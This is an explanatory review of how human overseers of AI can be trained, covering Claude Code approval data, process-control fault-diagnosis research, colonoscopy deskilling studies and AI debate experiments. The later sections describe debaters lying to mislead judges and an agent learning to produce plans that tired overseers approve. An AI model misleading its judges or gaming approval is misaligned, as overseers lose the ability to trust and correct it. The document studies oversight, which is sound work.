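Many overseers learn by using the system and never take a course. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, are an unusually well-documented example. By default, the agent has required users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed automatically and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

In early 2026, Anthropic studied how people's oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often, particularly during complex tasks. Use of automatic approval rises, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750, while the interruption rate rises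 from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9%.

These figures can't show whether experience improves sensitivity, because they don't distinguish interruptions that caught a mistake from those that stopped good work. Experienced users may have learned which situations deserve their attention, as a good course would teach them. But users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, and once they switch to automatic approval they have to interrupt instead, so part of the rise in interruptions may be the same objections made in another way. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have given up long before their 750th session. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

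People who must approve each action may not review it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. It acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case approving nearly all of them would be correct. Planting a few harmful requests among the real ones would help show whether users are reviewing carefully. Anthropic has made a more automatic mode the default on several plans, and says that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. If approving actions one by one did teach people where the agent goes wrong, new users will get less of that practice.

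Experience doing the underlying work can also mislead people about what oversight involves. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded a set of answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish, and many were frustrated. One participant blamed the layout of the materials for bringing back old grading habits.

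The advantage of regrading is that a grader who forms her own opinion first is less prone to automation bias. It might be the best method for checking five answers, but with 82 answers and 20 minutes, she never reaches many of them, and any errors in those go through even if she could have spotted them.

The participants proposed checking selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, and those that would make a student fail. The last group is a sensible priority because a mistake there does the most harm. The other choices were guesses about where the AI would go wrong, and the participants had been given no information that could confirm them. One said that knowing more about the system would have made it easier to concentrate on overseeing it. If they had spent an hour on examples of its past grading errors, they could have learned whether answers with full marks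 were worth checking.

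## Preparing for errors nobody has seen before

An hour spent studying an AI grader's past mistakes prepares overseers for more mistakes of the same kind. But the grader may also make new kinds of mistakes, which instructors can't show trainees in advance. Chemical plants and power stations faced this problem decades ago, when automatic controls took over the routine work of keeping temperatures, flows and pressures within limits. Operators then mostly watched the controls and stepped in when something went wrong.

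In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered how to train those operators for unforeseen failures. Her answer partly supports each side of the training dispute.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with the cases that designers did not foresee, which automation leaves to people. When operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the usual actions may not work. Operators then need to be more skilled than average.

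Simulators can prepare operators for some of these occasions. But instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, and even when they can predict a fault that has never happened, they may not know how the plant would behave. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, so operators have to notice when a procedure doesn't fit and fill in the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She concluded that training for extreme situations must teach "general strategies rather than specific responses".

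That conclusion alone would favor general training. But she also thought that operators could devise a new strategy only if they knew the process well, and that this knowledge grows only when people use it and find out whether it worked. She argued that operators who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand much of it, because they have nothing to connect it to, and won't remember much of it either. A critical thinking course that never mentions the plant would have the same weakness.

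Bainbridge wanted operators to drill specific responses to failures that leave little time for thought. That takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and instructors must understand the system's failures well enough to be sure the training covers every category. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted the plant to respond automatically.

For the rest, Bainbridge recommended practice at solving problems with the information available. An instructor can simulate a rare fault without telling the trainees what it is, so they have to work it out. Because the instructor already knows the fault, this prepares trainees for faults that are new to everyone only if solving one unfamiliar problem makes people better at solving the next. Bainbridge argued for this approach but did not test it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch concludes that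 the issues she raised remain unresolved, and repeats that operators will have limited ability to diagnose faults that no simulator could show them.

### Recognising a fault and tracing it

People can find a fault by recognising its symptoms, like a mechanic who has heard the same rattle before. They can also find it by ruling out the parts of the system that are working normally until only the faulty one is left. *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (Hunt, 1981) describes a computer model of how people look for faults, with rules for both methods. The model reproduced half of people's actions exactly, which fits the idea that people mix the two.

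Recognition is fast, but it works only for symptoms that someone has seen before. Tracing takes longer and requires people to know how each part normally behaves, but not what every fault looks like, so it should work better on a new fault.

*Training Process Control Skills* (Shepherd, 1992) describes a course that teaches operators to trace faults. Trainees first learn how the plant's units and control loops work and fit together. They then learn five to ten rules of thumb. One is to find where the trouble starts, which in a simple plant is near the abnormal reading furthest upstream. Another is to check whether the controls in that area are working properly. If they are, a high level in a tank and a low flow out of it suggest a blocked outlet. After each new rule, trainees practise on faults they can solve with the rules learned so far.

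Trainees might still get the right answer by recognising a familiar display. To prevent this, the instructor hides all the readings and reveals each one only when a trainee asks for it, which also lets the instructor see which method the trainee is using. The same technique might work for overseers of AI. An instructor could hide a patient's notes and earlier scans until the radiologist asks for them, and see whether she asks for the ones that could prove the bleed detector wrong.

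Shepherd says that people who learn to trace faults by rules, unlike people who rely on pattern recognition, can diagnose faults they have never seen. He gives no figures, but other researchers have tested parts of the claim.

### Practice on faults in no real machine

In *Human Problem Solving Performance in a Fault Diagnosis Task*, Rouse (1978) expected automation to leave people with problems they couldn't solve by rote. His group at the University of Illinois studied whether people could learn fault-finding from puzzles that didn't represent any real machine. *Computer-Based Simulations for Maintenance Training* (Knerr, Simutis and Johnson, 1979), a report for the US Army, describes five of the group's experiments.

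The Army mostly taught mechanics step-by-step procedures for one piece of equipment at a time. In a year-long study of a brigade-sized unit, 42% of the parts that mechanics sent for repair from one type of armoured vehicle still worked. Knerr and colleagues attribute this partly to training that does not transfer to other equipment, but acknowledge that staff turnover and pressure from commanders may also have contributed.

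The simpler of the two puzzles is a network of up to 49 numbered components with random connections. A working component outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, while a broken component always outputs 0. Trainees see the network's final outputs and test connections one at a time to find the one broken component.

Suppose component 12 feeds both 20 and 21, and 20 sends out a 1 while 21 sends out a 0. Component 20 can send out a 1 only if it receives a 1 from 12, so 12 and everything that feeds it must be working. The fault is therefore in 21 itself or in a component that feeds it through one of its other inputs.

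Some trainees practised with a computer aid that crossed out each component once the results ruled it out. In one experiment, aviation maintenance students practised on the puzzles with or without the aid, then moved on to simulated equipment. They received a diagram and a symptom, such as an engine that turns over but won't start, and had to repair the fault as cheaply as possible. Students who had practised with the aid spent less, and they used free gauge readings more and expensive tests less. In Hunt's experiment, 34 people solved 5,440 problems over ten weeks, and using the aid on abstract networks again reduced their errors on simulated equipment.

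People can therefore apply some of what they learn from an abstract puzzle to a task that resembles real work. But both comparisons are between abstract practice with the aid and abstract practice without it. They can't show whether an hour of puzzles helps a mechanic more than an hour on the simulated engines, which is what someone choosing between general and specific training needs to know.

The aid did not always help people learn. When the researchers allowed only 30, 60 or 90 seconds for each network, people who had practised with the aid did no better once they lost it. First-semester students also failed to improve at the same puzzle without the aid. Knerr and colleagues suggest that these beginners may have used the aid to make the task easier without trying to understand how it helped. Overseers who have only seconds for each output could similarly struggle to apply a strategy they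 learned without time pressure.

### A logic game against practice on the task

Another experiment in the Army report comes closer to comparing general with specific practice. Researchers randomly assigned 42 soldiers to three groups, all of which learned to read diagrams of logic circuits. One group spent an extra hour practising on diagrams. The second spent the hour playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game that rewards deduction, and the third played blackjack. On a test of 40 new diagrams, the extra practice group got 85% right, the Mastermind players 68% and the blackjack players 60%.

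Mastermind seems to have helped mainly with the harder diagrams. On the easiest level, which everyone had practised, Mastermind players got 58% right and blackjack players 63%. On the three harder levels, which neither group had practised, Mastermind players averaged 71% and blackjack players 60%. Supporters of general training would expect this pattern, but the harder diagrams always came last, so the Mastermind players may just have taken longer to settle into the test. Knerr and colleagues suspect these players found diagrams dull after the game.

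The soldiers with extra diagram practice did best at every level, though they had also practised on the harder diagrams. Knerr and colleagues still conclude that the game was as effective as the extra practice, because the difference between 85% and 68% was not statistically significant. With so few soldiers in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The group with extra practice was also significantly better when the researchers counted only attempted diagrams. The game may have been better than nothing, but the experiment gives little reason to choose it over practice on the task.

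### Explanations, rules and drill

Instructors who teach people about a particular system still have to decide what to teach. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list four ways to teach troubleshooting, which Morris and Rouse identified in 1985: explaining the theory behind the system, letting trainees practise, guiding them in using what they know about the system, and giving them rules to follow. Courses often combine several of these.

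In a 1988 experiment on diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant, one group studied a technical account of the plant and the other studied a set of diagnostic rules. Both groups got better at finding the faults they had practised. The group with the technical account did better on new faults from the same categories, but neither group could solve new faults from different categories. Both groups then transferred their skill well to a second plant, which had the same components in a different layout.

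The result suggests that an explanation can help people with faults their rules don't quite fit. This doesn't contradict Shepherd, who compared rules with pattern recognition and also wanted trainees to learn how the plant works.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether transfer will be near or far. People coped with the second plant but failed on the new categories of fault, although a different plant sounds like a bigger change than a new fault in a familiar one. If overseers of AI are similar, a radiologist might do well with a rival bleed detector that has familiar weaknesses, but badly with a new kind of error in the detector she uses every day.

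Another experiment tested a fuller explanation. One group learned how a plant's parts were connected, what each part did, how a change in one affected others, and how the plant's controls and instruments worked. Three other groups learned rules of thumb, a fixed fault-finding procedure, or a way of modelling the plant's behaviour. All four groups became accurate on the original plant, so testing them only on that plant would have given no reason to prefer one course over another.

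The differences appeared when conditions changed. When the same plant ran automatically, people who had learned about its connections did better than those who had learned the rules or the fixed procedure. They were also the most accurate group on a new plant, both on their first attempt and with further practice. But their training took more mental effort, because they had to work out a method of diagnosis from the explanation themselves.

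People prepared best for a new plant by studying another one in detail, as supporters of specific training can point out, but this helped because it gave them an understanding they could apply elsewhere, which supports general training. This suggests that the two sides sometimes treat two choices as one: whether to teach people about a particular system, and whether to teach them its known faults or how it works.

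In *Training for Generalization*, Billman, Catrambone and colleagues tested whether explanations help more when trainees connect them with the steps they carry out. They taught two groups, 27 aeronautics students in total, to operate simulated equipment from the International Space Station. Both groups received the same facts and ran the same procedures, but one group matched the steps of each procedure to diagrams of the equipment, while the other studied the procedures and diagrams separately.

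The students who had made the connections succeeded significantly more often on one of five practical tasks. When asked to write a procedure for testing a valve, which nobody had taught them to do, their median score was 15, compared with 5 for the others. But the two groups had similar success on the two tasks closest to dealing with an unexpected failure, in which a procedure would fail unless the students first changed the state of the equipment. Billman and colleagues call the study exploratory, and with so many comparisons between small groups, the significant results could be partly luck.

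Billman and colleagues also cite an experiment from 2000 in which trainees learned a model of a specific device and a general troubleshooting procedure. These trainees transferred their skills much better than those who took the standard course. The combination is close to what Bainbridge recommended, since it gives people both a strategy and the knowledge they need to use it.

Drill has advantages too. In another experiment, 40 students from technical subjects received five hours of training on a simulated process-control task and took tests immediately afterwards and two and six weeks later. Students who drilled were best at diagnosing familiar faults. A course in shifting attention between parts of the task and keeping track of the whole system helped students diagnose new ones. An organisation that wants both skills may therefore have to divide its training time between the two methods.

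### A strategy that crossed from programs to circuits

With enough practice, people may be able to apply a strategy to a subject they have never studied. Lee and Pennington (1993), in *The Effect of Experience on Across-Domain Transfer of Diagnostic Skill*, asked 16 graduate students to find faults in computer programs and electronic circuits. Eight were programmers with an average of about ten years' experience, and eight were studying English literature. The two groups had similar scores on the graduate entrance exam. None of them knew much about electronics, so the researchers explained how each circuit element worked and answered questions.

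Lee and Pennington scored each person's method from 0, for testing parts at random, to 3, for working out from the wrong output which parts could have caused it. The programmers averaged 2.8 on both programs and circuits, while the literature students averaged 1.5 on both. The programmers seem to have applied their usual strategy to circuits once someone gave them the missing facts.

This is better evidence for far transfer than the puzzle experiments provide, but it doesn't show that a short course would work. The programmers had practised for years, and people who already think this way may be more likely to take up programming. Both tasks also displayed the expected result next to the actual one, so a programmer could start from the difference. An overseer of AI usually has only the system's answer and must work out what the right one would be.

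### Why varied practice can make people more flexible

Programmers see many different bugs in ten years, and the variety may matter as much as the amount of practice. Suppose a course shows radiologists 20 scans on which a detector missed a bleed, and every bleed is thin and lies along the membrane folds of a patient over 75. Trainees might learn to check the folds, or they might learn only to distrust the detector when the patient is old. Either habit would get every practice scan right.

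Now suppose the 20 misses include both fresh and older bleeds, in several places and in patients of all ages. Age and location no longer predict the misses, so trainees have to look for something else, and they may notice that in every case the blood looks much like whatever is next to it. A radiologist who has learned this can suspect that the detector may miss a kind of bleed the course never included. She would also need to see scans the detector got right, because otherwise she could not tell whether the similarity had anything to do with the misses.

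Some research supports this reasoning. Billman and colleagues cite work showing that people form more general ideas when they study varied examples or compare examples that look different on the surface. Lee and Pennington cite experiments in which extensive and varied practice helped people apply what they learned in one subject to another, though critics replied that the practice and test problems looked alike.

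When a course covers more kinds of error, trainees see fewer examples of each in the same number of hours. If a hospital knows that most of its detector's misses are of two types, it could reasonably spend most of the course on those.

Trainees also need practice at noticing errors that nobody has announced. If an instructor tells them that the next scan contains a mistake, they practise finding it but not suspecting it. In the fault-finding experiments with networks, engines and circuits, people knew from the start that something was broken. An overseer of AI usually has to decide first whether there is anything to look for. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people do once they suspect a fault than of whether they will suspect one.

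Even a varied course may not prepare people for errors outside the categories it includes. In the 1988 experiment, neither group could solve faults from new categories. The engineering students in the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues became more careful only about the function they had seen fail. Including failures of every function the system performs should help, but a course's designers can't know which categories of error they have missed.

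### What carries over to AI systems

Engineers can draw a diagram of a chemical plant, and the plant has to obey the laws of physics. An operator who understands both can work out what would happen if a particular valve stuck, even if it never has. Overseers of a language model have no comparable diagram. The model's developers know how they built it, but an overseer can't use that knowledge to work out which part produced a false date or what else that part will get wrong. She can't test the parts one by one either. Unlike a stuck valve, which often stays stuck until someone finds it, a language model may also answer a question wrongly once and correctly the next time.

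Faults in a plant also tend to produce an abnormal reading somewhere. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Language models often fail without an obvious sign, because a false sentence can read as well as a true one. An overseer who can't see anything abnormal can't use Shepherd's advice to look near the abnormal reading furthest upstream.

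Tracing is more useful for the equipment and software around a model. If a hospital's bleed detector stops flagging scans, the cause may be the scanner, the network that carries the images, the detector or the program that displays its results. Staff can check each in turn, much as an operator would check the parts of a plant.

An AI agent that works in steps can also leave a record that an overseer can search. Suppose an agent takes 16 steps to prepare a report, and a mistake in one step makes the final total wrong. The overseer can first check the result after step 8. If it is wrong, the mistake is in the first eight steps; otherwise it came later. By halving the remaining steps each time, she can find the mistake in four checks, whereas checking the steps in order could take 15.

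This works only if the mistake carries through to the end and she can tell whether each intermediate result is right. She also needs time to understand what the agent has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An overseer who takes over halfway through an agent's task starts without that knowledge. People may also notice less when they only watch. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

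Bainbridge thought that monitoring could become impossible when a computer made the decisions. The computer considers more factors than operators can, and does so faster, so they can't check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, she asked, how can the operators know which decisions to accept?

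Overseers of AI are not always in that position. A radiologist can examine the scan herself, and anyone with access to a library catalogue can check whether a reference exists. But without a diagram of how a model should behave, an overseer usually has to rely on her knowledge of the subject to recognize a right answer.

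## How much an overseer must know about the subject

General training and system-specific training both help an overseer decide which outputs to doubt. How well she can then tell whether a doubtful output is wrong depends largely on what she knows about the subject. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, notes about the AI's weak spots helped people classify woodpeckers but not hotel reviews, which they had no good way to judge themselves.

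An overseer can sometimes check work that she could not do. Someone who can't write a legal brief can still look up whether the cases cited in one exist. But the brief may misread a real case, and only a person who knows some law would notice. When no simple check is available, the overseer has to compare the output with her own answer, so the quality of her answer matters.

### What an overseer's own answer is worth

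Suppose an AI system answers 75% of two-option questions correctly. An overseer answering alone gets 55% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The AI is right and she is wrong on 0.75 × 0.45, or about 34%, of the questions. She is right and the AI is wrong on 0.25 × 0.55, or about 14%. The AI is therefore right in about 71% of their disagreements, so if she overrules it whenever her answer differs, she introduces more errors than she corrects.

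If p is her accuracy and a is the AI's, overruling it on every disagreement helps only if

p(1 − a) > a(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > a. An overseer who has nothing to go on but her own answer must be better at the task than the AI.

An overseer can manage with less knowledge if she can tell which answers she knows. Suppose she is certain about one question in five, is always right about those, and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right. Alone, she would get 60% right. Suppose also that the AI is right 75% of the time, both on the questions she is certain about and on the others. If she answers the questions she is certain about and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, together they get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, right, which is better than either would do alone.

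Experiments broadly fit this reasoning. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

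Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. On factual exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, though the longer conversations may also have been about harder questions. If people succeeded by filling gaps in the model's knowledge this way, the strategy will stop working as models come to contain the facts that people supplied.

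### When to trust an expert's judgement

Experts often recognise a problem before they can explain it. Psychologists who study expert intuition generally trust it only when the same signs usually mean the same thing and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn those signs. Weather forecasters meet both conditions because they see recurring kinds of weather and get daily feedback on their forecasts.

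A radiologist has fairly good conditions for learning to read scans. Fresh blood looks much the same from one patient to the next, and she learns about some of her mistakes from operations, later scans and colleagues. Judging when an AI system is wrong is a separate skill, and she has less opportunity to learn it. The system's errors may be regular for a while, but an update can change them, and a language model's errors may vary from day to day.

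Feedback is a bigger problem. If the radiologist rejects an output, a colleague will probably look into it. If she approves a wrong one, she may not find out for months, if ever. She may remember it as another case the system got right, and trust the system more because of an error she missed. Years of approving outputs could therefore make an overseer more confident without improving her sensitivity. Planted errors can supply some of the missing feedback.

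An expert can usually judge a scan more reliably than she can predict when the software will fail. This is a reason for her to form her own opinion before she sees the software's answer, if she has time.

Experts who don't do this can be badly misled, as the very experienced radiologists were in the mammogram experiment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field. Their example is an experienced programmer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. She knows enough to follow the code and may overestimate how well she can judge it.

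### The colonoscopy studies

Overseers may also lose expertise by working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, examinations were done with or without the AI, depending on their date.

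The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors were specialists with an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

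Because this was an observational study, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the study has no data on how long they searched. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

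The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think the software made up for part of a decline in the doctors' own detection. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have been lower both with and without AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience lost an ability within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI helped them look for polyps. Doctors can go back to searching carefully more easily than they can relearn how to recognise an adenoma.

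*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study. A Norwegian trial published in June, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had tested for the same effect and not found it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

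| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and about 17 months passed between their first and last phases on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so the trial doesn't rule out modest deskilling.

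Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it. The harm may therefore be temporary. Even temporary harm would matter for an overseer whose system suddenly fails, because she has to take over while she is still used to its help.

### Losing expertise, or never gaining it

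*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Most of what overseers do is cognitive, so if they are like pilots, the skills they use most are the ones more likely to fade, and a long career won't make up for a lack of recent practice.

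People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the expertise. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. AI may also help some beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally, but the study covered only six people.

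Employers may have good financial reasons to let expertise decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the organisation decides how much practice to pay for. Human skill prevents fewer additional errors when a better checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. An organisation with the best checker stops paying for routine practice, and it catches 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails.

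Those two figures for the first failure correspond to d′ values of about 2.3 and 0.9 at the illustration's false-alarm rate of 5%. The second organisation could catch 50.6% of errors if its staff objected more readily, but their false-alarm rate would rise to 20% and their sensitivity would stay the same. The percentages are assumed, not measured in a real workplace, but the model still shows that an organisation can lose the ability to check its AI through sensible decisions.

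In an August 2026 position paper about AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who approve one step after another stop gathering evidence and considering alternatives, and gradually lose the knowledge they need to intervene. They also worry about a feedback loop in which an agent trained on tired overseers' approvals may become better at producing plans that tired people approve.

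Mitchell and colleagues answer the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow and authorise while it is running. This difference explains why oversight is harder, but it doesn't show that overseers lose their skills. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, or people's own accounts of losing concentration, and the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict. Their advice that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI is sensible even if the danger is smaller than they think, because this practice also shows whether overseers still have the skill.

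### Judging work beyond the overseer's expertise

Practice can't prepare an overseer to judge work she was never able to understand. An AI system might write a mathematical proof that few people can follow, or a policy proposal that draws on more fields than any one person knows. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) considered how people could judge such work, focusing on a method called debate.

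In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. The judge may know much less than either system, but she doesn't have to think of the arguments herself. If one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. She can check both claims. The hope is that each system will expose the other's false statements, so that telling the truth is the best way to win.

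Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses, so it would work only for judges above some threshold of ability. A judge who follows the arguments and changes her mind when someone reveals her bias would reach better answers than she could alone. But if she welcomes evidence for what she already believes, she would reward the debater who misleads her, and training would make the systems better at misleading her. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and say the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

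They proposed finding, training or assembling "superjudges" who are reliably above the threshold, much as the Good Judgment Project had identified unusually good forecasters and improved others with brief training. Researchers could find good judges by comparing people's verdicts with those of known experts, or of people who had more time to think. They could train others through practice, lessons on avoiding bias, or exercises in mapping the structure of an argument.

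They could also put judges in teams. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so voting also helps only when each judge is right more often than not. But judges who read the same misleading argument probably won't make independent mistakes, so a real team would gain less.

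The plan depends on whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others. Irving and Askell acknowledge that expertise often doesn't carry over, but think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over. The case for general training makes the same assumption, but the conditions here are harder. When nobody knows the right answer, an instructor can't show trainees the system's past errors, so they have to learn on questions with known answers and then apply the skill to the rest.

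Researchers therefore need to test judges on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't. The wrong answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judges, and the judges must be able to check some of the facts. The debaters also need practice at lying, because a test with clumsy liars would make honesty look like a better strategy than it is.

The judge of a debate may not need to know the answer, but she has to know enough to understand what the debate is about. Irving and Askell tried debate informally with people as the debaters. In one game, two players who could see a photograph argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel chosen by each player. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But in a debate about theoretical computer science, a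 judge who was not an expert misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

### How human judges have done

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge an AI's answers in subjects they don't know. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, which an overseer would usually know at work. In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two possible answers to each question, discussed the question with a chatbot, and then chose again. The AI's answers, which the researchers had obtained beforehand, were right for three of each person's four questions.

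People got 55% right before the conversation and 71% afterwards, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. They ended up with the right answer on 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong. The overall score implies that they rejected its answer on about 18% of the questions it had got right. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which overstates how well they spotted the AI's errors, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the chatbot itself had argued for the right answer.

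Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a debate with one turn per side. They did better than the others on questions the AI had got wrong, without a corresponding loss on those it had got right. This could mean that seeing both sides improves sensitivity, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

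The study also measured general reasoning. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with the ability to judge formal arguments (0.15), but not with scores on a test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers. None of these abilities significantly predicted accuracy in the fuller statistical models. People who reason well may still judge claims about surgery or Lojban poorly if they lack the facts.

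Participants in the second study could look up the facts. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while GPT-4 got 75%.

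Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened among participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. GPT-4's explanation can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. People may have become more confident each time they confirmed one of the true statements. Online sources may also have been misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so confirmation bias is a likely cause but not a proven one.

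Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their results varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The pattern may be a coincidence, because the group was small and people weren't randomly assigned to it. But we would also expect it if seeing the AI's answer moves judges' accuracy towards the AI's own, raising weak judges' scores and lowering strong judges' scores.

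In the second study, legal, medical or language experience did not significantly predict success across all four subjects combined. This doesn't rule out a benefit from expertise within a single subject, because the questions on contracts and Lojban could easily hide a nurse's advantage on the surgery questions.

According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored only 50%. A real AI system would usually argue for the answer it rates as most likely, so accepting its answer would be a much stronger strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading AI model in which debate or a similar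 method had beaten that strategy.

A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges. Debate did not consistently help them more than an adviser that chose its own answer. With debate, the judges did better when the model they were overseeing was wrong but worse when it was right. The same pattern appears when an overseer becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

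None of these studies tested judge training. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first study completed a tutorial, which typically took 18 minutes, and received advice on questioning the chatbot, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer. Because nobody went without the advice, the study can't show whether it helped. For the second study, the researchers selected people who had been punctual, committed and cooperative in a short trial, but they didn't select for good judgement. Neither procedure included telling people after each question whether they had been right. The earlier debate experiments, as Recchia and colleagues describe them, varied the debaters and the rules, not the judges' training.

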